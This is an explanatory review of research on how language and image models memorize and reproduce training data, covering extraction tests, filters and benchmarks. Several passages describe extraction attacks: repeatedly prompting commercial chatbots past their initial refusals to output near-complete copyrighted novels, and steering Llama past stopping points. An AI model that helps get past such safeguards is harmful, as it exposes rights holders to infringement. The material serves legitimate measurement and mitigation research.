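| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

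All three models had Books3 in their training data, but a model doesn't necessarily memorize every book it was trained on. A book's popularity probably matters, since people quote popular books all over the web. Model size and training choices matter too. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% to 6% with two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

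To check for false matches, Cooper and colleagues ran the same program on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training. In the example they plot, the program extracted only the copyright notice. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, on a book by the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates. The program extracted only famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

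These coverage figures depend on the set-up. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also states that extraction results in general can change significantly with a different method, model or set of texts.

Coverage also doesn't show that anyone could extract the book, because the tester supplies the true text before every suffix. So Cooper and colleagues tried to generate the first Harry Potter novel from only its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, fed Llama 3.1 70B its own output and inserted a chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most other books they tested showed far less memorization.

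The 0.1% threshold is cautious. The *First Principles* paper sets a lower one for each book by pairing it with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training. The threshold is the highest probability the model gives to any original passage in the newer book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. Cooper and colleagues call a passage above its threshold memorized because it is more probable than anything the model produces by general skill.

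By that standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. But sampling up to 100,000 times per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book. A passage with probability 10<sup>−21</sup> would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorized and obtainable within a realistic number of tries. The 12.3% figure is more useful to a developer worried about what users will see, though it still assumes a user who supplies the preceding text and samples up to 100,000 times per passage.

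### Long copies from chatbots

The prefix test works poorly on a commercial chatbot, because a chatbot tends to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it. Companies also rarely let outsiders see token probabilities. A tester can still ask the chatbot to continue a book and compare the output with the original, but the comparison needs a measure suited to long texts with small differences.

One simple measure is the longest common substring, the longest run of words that appears in both texts. In a made-up example, the twenty-word original reads, "The lamp went out at nine, and Marta heard the gate swing open in the wind behind the old mill," and the model writes, "The lamp went out at nine, and Marta heard a gate swing open in the wind beside an old mill." The longest shared run is the first nine words, which is 45% of the original. That understates the copying, because one changed word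 ends the run.

Near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, allows for such breaks. A program finds the matching runs, joins those that are close together, discards any that are still too short, and divides the number of matched words left by the length of the original. In the example, the runs are nine words, six words ("gate swing open in the wind") and two words ("old mill"). If the program joins runs that are one word apart and keeps only results of at least ten words, the first two runs join to make 15 matched words, because the changed word between them doesn't count. The program discards "old mill" because it is two words away and too short to keep by itself. The nv-recall is 15/20, or 75%.

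Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use much stricter settings to rule out coincidence. They first join matching runs up to two words apart and drop any under 20 words. They then join the remaining runs up to ten words apart and drop any under 100 words. They count only text in the book's original order, so the measure can miss some real copying.

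They tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, on eleven copyrighted books and two in the public domain. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of the book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text. Two of the models first refused. For the first Harry Potter novel the results were:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest near copy (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
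|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most of the experiments gave an nv-recall of 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Randomly chosen books would probably have given lower scores. As a control, they tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue even its opening.

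The table doesn't rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one, choosing those that extracted the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% (about 3,200 words) measures how much it would output before refusing, which may be less than it has memorized. All the figures measure how much the models can reproduce under deliberate pressure, and they don't show whether the models copy in response to ordinary requests.

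Nv-recall also misses any likeness that isn't word for word. GPT-4.1 scored zero when it continued George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Yet its text had Ser Waymar facing the Others in the snow with his sword raised, much as in the novel's prologue, and a reader would recognize the book at once.

These models are already old. Later studies in 2026 used models of the same age or older. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and *First Principles* used Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The numbers don't apply to newer products, which may have different training data and stronger safeguards. Larger models tend to memorize more, but developers can reduce how much memorized text reaches users by removing duplicates from the training data or filtering outputs, so it isn't obvious whether newer products reproduce more of it or less.

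### Searching the training data

The prefix test and nv-recall both start from a text the tester has chosen, but a developer looking for unintended copies may not know which texts to choose. Searching the training data avoids this problem by starting from the model's output. A program takes each run of words the model has written and looks for it anywhere in the data.

Developers can search even enormous collections of training text for a phrase. The program first sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, it looks in the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching eight trillion positions takes only about 43 steps. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, offers this kind of search for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public.

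A match shows that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the model copied it. A short or common phrase can match by chance, so the 50-token rule applies here too. An exact search also misses passages with a few changed words, and it can't find a copied plot or character.

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data because the company doesn't release it. They can search a substitute, but then a missing match is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two collections of web text totaling over 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or in LibGen, an online library of pirated books. They take this as strong circumstantial evidence that the companies trained on whole books, not just excerpts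 from websites. The inference is reasonable, but the web collections may differ from the companies' data, and only the companies can check.

### Planted strings and membership inference

A developer can also plant test strings, known as canaries, in the training data. Suppose it adds the sentence "Marta's locker code is 7291". After training, it ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them. If 7291 comes first, the model has memorized the sentence. If it comes somewhere in the middle, there is no sign of memorization. Hayes and colleagues describe this 2019 method as measuring how many guesses an attacker would need.

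Canaries give clear results because the developer knows exactly what it planted and how often. But those results apply to the planted strings, which differ from real works. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' experiments, for example, models reproduced triggered sequences far more often than random ones. Testing for a random code that appears once also reveals little about whether a model has memorized a novel that thousands of websites quote. And since developers must plant canaries before training, outsiders can't use them to test a finished model.

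Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The usual clue is that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it has trained on. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester needs controls, which are similar texts that the model can't have seen. The *First Principles* paper makes this a formal test. The tester scores the suspect passage and, say, 999 controls. If four controls score at least as high as the passage, the result is (1 + 4)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. An unseen passage of the same kind would rank this high only 0.5% of the time, so the passage was probably in the data.

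The result depends on the controls, which should be text the model hasn't seen. Suitable controls aren't always available. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. New books can also contain old text. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had seen elsewhere, so Cooper and colleagues had to remove such quotations before using the book as a control. Testing many passages also produces false alarms. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, a test would wrongly flag about 50 of 10,000 unseen passages.

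A text with a low score may still have been in the training data, because models forget or never memorize most of that data. Users may also be unable to get a high-scoring text out of the model, as the tiny probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* illustrate.

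## How often does a language model copy when nobody asks it to?

Most people who receive copied text from a chatbot get it unintentionally, while asking for something like a cover letter or a tutorial. The relevant measure for them is propensity, which is how often a model copies in ordinary use. Prefix tests and the book experiments measure capability, because the tester picks a text the model has probably memorized and a prompt likely to bring it out. The resulting rates can be far higher than those ordinary users see, but they can also be lower if ordinary prompts lead to texts the tester didn't think to try.

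A model with a low propensity to copy can still copy a lot on a service that writes millions of answers a day. A low propensity also does little to reassure the owner of a book that the model has largely memorized, and capability tests are still the right tool for that owner.

### Everyday requests

OpenAI has argued that copying is rare outside deliberate extraction. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of such copying by chatbots in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They sent 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts asked for texts such as a satire about bad coffee, a travel post about Rwanda, letters, tutorials and book reviews. More than half of the prompts came from two Reddit forums.

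The companies don't publish their training data, so Aerni and colleagues compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that are in runs of at least 50 characters found word for word in that text. For example, a 2,000-character answer with matching runs of 60, 80 and 100 characters has an overlap rate of 12%. They didn't count text that the model could have copied from the prompt.

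The average rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations from two public logs. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles reached 27%. The true overlap with the training data is probably higher, because the web collection lacks newer pages and private sources.

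Some of this overlap is ordinary phrasing, and Aerni and colleagues tested for that in two ways. They asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. They also compared the models with people who had answered the same Reddit prompts or reviewed the same films. The median human text had no overlap, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. Among the human texts, only the film reviews had a high average overlap, above 7%. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped by at least 80%, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site, and 21 came from other websites.

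The 15% figure consists mostly of short matches. About 2.5% of the answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Among the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. A copyright owner would care much more about these rare long matches than about the average.

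Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average from around 16% to around 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But some answers still contained copied runs of 600 to 700 characters.

Those models date from 2024, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *StoryScope* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from prompts reconstructed from existing human stories. Between 0.43% and 1.17% of the generated stories shared a 13-word run with the matching human story, beyond what chance would produce, and 0.07% to 0.32% met a stricter test for near-verbatim copying. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. The generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the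 originals, and the longest shared runs were entries in reference lists. Both studies compared each output only with the text behind its prompt and would have missed copying from anywhere else, so their low rates aren't comparable with Aerni and colleagues' figures.

### Ordinary prompts and an attack on the same model

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used a framework called PROPME to measure both models' capability to leak training data and their propensity to do so. They tested three models whose training data is public. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on a mixture that is two-thirds Danish, from a collection called Dynaword. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, about six trillion tokens of mostly web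 text. The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish data, which gave them four pairs of model and collection.

Each model wrote 10,000 outputs in each of five settings. In the attack, it received the first 50 tokens of a training document. In the four ordinary settings it received:

- nothing at all
- a single common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence resembling the training data but from a source the model had not seen, such as a newer Wikipedia article

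Barmina and colleagues removed any sentences that occurred in the training data, to keep them from becoming accidental attacks. For OLMo 3, they removed 826 of 2,000 everyday sentences. They then searched the full training data for every output using SIMPLETRACE, which follows the same procedure as OLMoTrace but handles large batches.

Everyday sentences led to a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs, and the sentences closer to the training data did so in 1.4% to 2.8%. The attack did so in 9.0% to 13.6%. With no prompt, though, the models copied about as much as under attack, or more, in three of the four pairs:

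| Model and training data | No prompt | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | about 18% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11% | about 10% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 9.0% |

Barmina and colleagues summarize each comparison with a propensity score:

$$\text{propensity score}=\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

Here $f_p$ is the amount of copying in an ordinary setting and $f_c$ the amount under attack. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For the natural sentences, it is between 0.035 and 0.22. (The two approximate figures in the table come from solving the formula for the missing number.) The score is relative, so a model that almost never copies could also score 0.5, and Barmina and colleagues advise reading it together with the two rates.

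DFM Decoder is the exception in the table because, without a prompt, it mostly writes Danish, which can't match English data. Barmina and colleagues also measured near-verbatim recall, on which only OLMo 3 scored clearly higher than the attack. The scores in the other two pairs were too close to tell which was higher.

Most of the long matches without a prompt were boilerplate. Licences and code made up about half of the matches inspected for Comma, and code and coding exercises made up 72 of the 100 inspected for OLMo 3. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. But boilerplate can't explain all the copying, because 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt and 5.1% of those under attack still contained copied runs that occur only once in the training data.

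Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs from the attack reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document in the prompt, so most of the long matches came from other documents. The standard prefix test would miss these matches because it compares the output only with the expected continuation.

These results come from base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and none of the prompts came from real users, so the rates may not carry over to a chat product. The comparison with everyday sentences is still good evidence that a prefix attack greatly overstates how much a model copies when given such sentences.

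### What should count as a copy

All of these rates depend on the minimum length of a match. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, checked text written by Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model, against the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In the model's stories, 97.4% of five-token runs appeared somewhere in the Pile, compared with 7.5% of eleven-token runs. Depending on the length chosen, someone could report that nearly all or very little of the text in the same stories is unoriginal.

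Aerni and colleagues set their minimum match at 50 characters, about a quarter to a third of the length of the 50 tokens that extraction studies usually require. They chose the shorter length because ordinary prompts produce less copying, and they accept that it catches both common phrases and distinctive ones. One match was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Another, "they had to be very careful not to let the German", appears on only a handful of web pages. A 50-token minimum excludes more coincidental matches. In Barmina and colleagues' data, sentences that did not occur in the training data still contained matching runs of up to 49 tokens. But the longer minimum also misses a copied haiku or a line from a song.

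Length alone can't settle whether a match is a problem. Users often want famous quotations, and the problem is then whether the model credits the right person, which Aerni and colleagues found that models do unreliably. People are supposed to reproduce software licences word for word, and some code has only one natural form.

In an early study of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 suggestions made to its own employees during an internal trial. A program flagged 473 suggestions that shared at least 60 "words" with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation as words. Removing near-repeats left 185. The researcher then set aside 144 of these by hand because they were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the obvious way to do a common task. The remaining 41 were recitations, about one in 11,000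 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks of a programmer's use.

So fewer than one in ten of the flagged matches were the kind of copying that concerned GitHub. Deciding which matches count is a judgement call, and GitHub was judging its own product, but it published the matches so that others could classify them differently.

The Copilot study also makes the empty prompt look less artificial because, although nobody sends a chatbot an empty message, programmers often open empty files. GitHub found that Copilot mostly quoted when the file contained little context. It once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. All 41 recitations came from code that occurred in at least ten files, and 35 from code in more than a hundred.

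### Training a model not to copy

Chen and colleagues developed ParaPO, which trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to the original. They gave the model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. They had another model paraphrase each passage, then adjusted the first model's weights to make the paraphrase more likely and the original less likely.

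Llama 3.1 8B closely reproduced 15.6% of test passages from books before this training and 1.6% after it. In the stories, poems and speeches it wrote, the share of eleven-token runs that also appear in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. Unlearning methods aimed at the books cut close reproduction of the book passages to 0.4% or less, but hardly changed the overlap in creative writing.

The method also made the model worse at quoting. When Chen and colleagues asked for the text of public-domain books and poems by title, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 58.0 to 53.5. To reduce these losses, they made a version in which an instruction tells the model whether copying is allowed. On Tulu 3 8B, creative-writing overlap fell from 8.7% to 6.3% with copying off, and quotation barely changed with copying on, going from 28.0% to 27.5%. However,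 turning copying off lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 32.8 to 23.9.

Ordinary chatbot training had already cut the overlap in creative writing from 17.3% in Llama 3.1 8B to 8.7% in Tulu 3 8B, which is the same model after that training. This is one reason to think that Barmina and colleagues' base models copy more than a finished product would. Chen and colleagues tested ParaPO only on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so it isn't clear how well it works on larger ones.

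### Filtering the output

A filter is meant to keep a model from outputting memorized text, but it doesn't remove that text from the model. The simplest kind, MemFree, checks whether each new token would complete a sequence from a list of protected text. If so, it uses the next most probable token instead.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, compared it with their own method, BloomScrub. BloomScrub searches a finished answer for long quotations, has a model rewrite them, and repeats until none is left. It searches with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a text collection that never misses a listed string but occasionally reports one that isn't there. To get enough copying to measure, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on *New York Times* articles and then prompted it with the articles' openings, so the test measured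 the model's ability to copy rather than how often it copies unprompted.

| Method | Longest copied run (characters) | Score on questions about the articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 47.9% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 44.2% |
| MemFree | 73 | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 47.8% |

Without a filter, around 20% of the answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. BloomScrub removed all of these, though 10.9% of its answers still contained one longer than 50 characters. Having the system refuse to answer in those cases reduced that share to zero but lowered the relevance of the answers from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. Some long matches are harmless and hard to rewrite, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters. MemFree blocks such names, and it sometimes drops word endings and leaves stray spaces while the rest of the copied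 sentence remains.

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) run the main model alongside a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and limit how far each token's probabilities can move from the safe model's. The method uses no list of protected works. Across six pairs of models, it closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion weights, it added only about 10% to the running overhead.

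The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that the guarantee is empty at the recommended setting. It limits the total departure from the safe model, measured in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). If the safe model gives a passage a probability of $e^{-S}$, then producing that passage every time requires a departure of *S* nats. For a typical 50-token passage from a protected book, *S* is about 160. The recommended setting allows 3 nats per token, or 600 nats over a 200-token answer, so the limit doesn't rule out copying the passage every time. A much tighter setting of 0.5 allows 100 nats, which still permits the passage up to 63% of the time. The method may well reduce copying in practice, as He and colleagues measured, but a developer shouldn't rely on the guarantee.

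Vijayavallabh instead has the safe model write several drafts and serves the best one. With 64 drafts, a passage can be at most 64 times as likely as under the safe model alone, so reproducing 50 protected tokens is still practically impossible. But every word comes from the safe model, and the largest one that passed Vijayavallabh's checks had only 7 billion weights.

Filters that match strings also can't catch copying in other words, such as GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones*.

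### What code assistants do now

Code assistants routinely filter their output. Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, it either discards a match or shows it with links to the matching files and any licences. GitHub says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match. The index leaves out private code and code stored outside GitHub, and it can be months old.

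Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* describes citations of sources and a setting that blocks suggestions that match those sources. In Amazon's coding tool Kiro, code with references is off unless users turn it on.

A match in these systems doesn't prove copying. GitHub suggests testing the feature by having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three and five with words. In GitHub's sample log, the result matches two public files, one under the GNU General Public License and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. Thousands of students have written nearly the same lines, so Copilot may not have copied either file.

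Copilot's coding agent, which writes code in the background without supervision, ignores the block setting, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). It adds matching code to the project and highlights the match in its log with a link to the original. This protects the customer only if somebody reads the log.

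## How are image models tested for copies and for characters the prompt never named?

Unlike copied text, a copied image rarely matches the original exactly, so testers of image models have to decide how similar an output must be to count as a copy. Copy tests check for near copies of particular training images, while character tests check for any recognizable character, celebrity or logo, even in a picture that matches no training image.

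### Near copies of training images

The best-known copy test produced the Ann Graham Lotz photograph. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured the distance between two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the pictures' pixel values, scaled to between 0 and 1, and *d* is the number of values. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if 1% of the values differ by the full range and the rest are identical. The researchers counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a near copy. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original, and the Lotz picture was 0.031 from its original.

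Stable Diffusion starts each picture from different random noise, so one caption should give a different picture each time. If the same picture keeps coming back, the model has probably memorized it. Nasr and colleagues tested for this by generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, or 175 million in all. They suspected a copy when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, and compared the suspects with the training images. Plain grey backgrounds made some unrelated pictures look alike, so the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two pictures by their worst-matching pair of tiles.

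Researchers found 94 near copies within the cutoff. They also inspected the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye and reported a total of 109, though the paper gives 13 additions, which would make 107. The reported total is about one copy per 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies. Recognizable people were the main subject of 58% of the copied pictures, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters.

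Because of the rule of 10 in 500, the test mostly finds copies that come up often. If a caption produces a copy 2% of the time, the test detects it about half the time, but at 1% it does so only about 3% of the time. A copy that appears once in a hundred tries would still reach many users of a popular product.

Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion, produced copies for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. This 2.3% rate can't be compared directly with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the longer list tested on Stable Diffusion included many less duplicated images. Tests on unusual images allow a better comparison. Nasr and colleagues extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in its training data, and none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity and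 its longer training on a smaller collection.

A fixed cutoff can also produce many false matches. When the researchers trained small models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, a strict cutoff of 0.05 flagged almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. They instead counted an output as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to its 50 nearest training images on average. Among about a million outputs, they found copies of 1,280 training images, roughly 2.5% of the collection.

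### Copied parts of a picture

Comparing images pixel by pixel misses a copied object, such as a sofa, when the rest of the scene is new. To find an embedding that recognizes copied objects and backgrounds, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared ten networks on ten image collections in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. In one collection, a diffusion model had kept a square patch of each photograph and filled in the other 80%. SSCD, a network trained to match pictures with altered copies of themselves, scored 96 out of 100 at finding the original photograph, while a version of CLIP scored 9. At matching photographs of the same Paris buildings, CLIP scored 69 and SSCD scored 46. An embedding that is good at finding copies can therefore be poor at recognizing the same subject in a different picture.

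An output can also combine a car from one photograph with a tree from another. An ordinary distance can't put the output very close to both photographs unless they are also close to each other, and these two have nothing in common. For some networks, Somepalli and colleagues solved this by splitting each embedding into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks and keeping the highest score.

One study generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 9,000 captions and searched 12 million of the model's training images for matches. About 170 pictures (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and many of these contained copied material. Prompts ending in "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time. No output matched the training image its caption came from, so a tester who compared only those pairs would have missed the copying.

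The 1.88% figure is about sixty times the rate Nasr and colleagues found, even though they chose their captions to bring out copies. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted, since only Somepalli and colleagues counted a copied sofa in an otherwise new picture as a match. Not every picture above their 0.5 threshold was a copy, and captions taken from the training data may bring out more copying than users' requests would. But their search covered less than 0.6% of the training images, and it missed a recognizable version of *The Scream* because the painting was in another part of the data.

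An embedding can miss a copied logo or other local detail because a score averaged over the whole picture dilutes it (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *AMCR*).

### What later tests changed

Making 500 pictures per caption takes a lot of computation. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that a memorized picture often appears after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still blurry. A tester can make four one-step pictures per caption and check whether their edges fall in the same places. Webster estimates that this takes about 2,000 times less computation.

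Webster also described template copies, which match a training image except in one part that varies. They often come from online shops that use the same photograph of furniture with many different carpets. Software that removes duplicates from training data tends to leave these photographs in because each picture as a whole differs from the others. The table gives the number of copies Webster found.

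| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| RealisticVision (Stable Diffusion 1 with further training) | No | 90 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

Removing duplicates seems to have eliminated most exact copies but only about half of the template copies. The counts for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are minimums, because Webster tested only the prompts that ranked highest in the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.

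Later researchers have reused Webster's prompts. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) generated 20 pictures from each of 446 prompts and counted a prompt as memorized if any picture had an SSCD score above 0.7 with the prompt's training image. If a prompt produces a copy 5% of the time, 20 pictures have a 64% chance of including one. Using the same prompts makes studies comparable, but the list is biased toward copies that the first Stable Diffusion models made and reveals little about what a newer model may have memorized instead.

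Fixes also work better on exact copies than on template copies. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), weakening the part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that connects the prompt to the picture cut the average SSCD score from 0.875 to 0.206 for exact copies, but only from 0.776 to 0.679 for template copies.

Partial copies are harder to score. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one template picture in full but still drew a person in the same pose. The researchers could match this image to its source only because they already knew the template from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

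These tests suit developers better than outsiders. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as captions, access to the training set or filtering a huge number of outputs.

### Characters without their names

Nasr and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. He was entirely recognizable in the result, but every training image was at a distance of more than 0.3 from it, so the picture didn't count as a copy. A copy test would probably also miss the SpongeBob that a CommonCanvas model drew.

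*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* was an early systematic test of whether image models generate popular characters, including when the prompt doesn't name them. It used prompts that named each of 50 characters, then indirect prompts, with GPT-4V, a model that can read images, judging the results. Playground v2.5, an open model, generated about 60% of the characters from their names and about 48% from 60-word descriptions. The keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

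The researchers also found that keywords worked best for producing a character if they often appeared with the character's name in LAION-2B captions, which supports the idea that the model picks up the association from captions. Five such keywords did almost as well as a 60-word description, and twenty did better. The researchers then wrote 100 descriptions per character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and the bottom-ranked ones still produced 16.

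OpenAI's DALL·E 3 rewrites users' prompts, partly to avoid copyrighted characters. When researchers imitated this step, the rewritten prompt for "Mario" described a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, blue overalls and a red cap. Rewriting reduced the number of characters produced from about 30 to 14. Combining rewriting with an instruction to avoid the character's name and typical features reduced it to about 4. That instruction requires the system to know which character to avoid, which is harder if the user hasn't named one.

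Yin and colleagues give examples closer to what someone might innocently type. A request for a man in a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park produced a close likeness of Mickey Mouse, and a request for men in red and yellow iron armour produced Iron Man. They chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such requests lead to a protected character.

### The Sony AI benchmark

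Hoag and colleagues, who work at Sony AI and its parent company, tested 14 image models in March 2026. Their list has 201 targets in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video game characters, and commercial logos. There are nine prompts for each target, or 1,809 in all:

- one that gives the name and a little context, such as the series a character comes from
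- two that add a description of up to 60 words to the name
- two lists of up to 50 keywords, without the name
- two descriptions of about 30 words, without the name
- two descriptions of about 60 words, without the name

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the descriptions and keywords, and a program rejected any that contained the target's name or a known alias. Each image model made two pictures for every prompt it didn't refuse. Another model, Qwen3-VL, which was not given the prompt or the target, judged whether each picture contained any recognizable character, celebrity or logo.

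Hoag and colleagues report two rates for each model. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model's safeguards blocked. The occurrence rate is the share of all prompts, including blocked ones, that led to a picture in which the detector found recognizable content. A model can therefore lower its occurrence rate just by refusing more prompts. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the occurrence rate by the share of prompts that weren't refused.

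| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Occurrence among prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 38% |
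| PixArt-Sigma | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |

Amazon's Titan has half the occurrence rate of FLUX.1-dev, but the two models' rates are equal on prompts that weren't refused. Titan's safeguards may still have had an effect, since the prompts they blocked may have been the riskiest ones. Hoag and colleagues say measuring that effect would take an experiment with the safeguards switched on and off.

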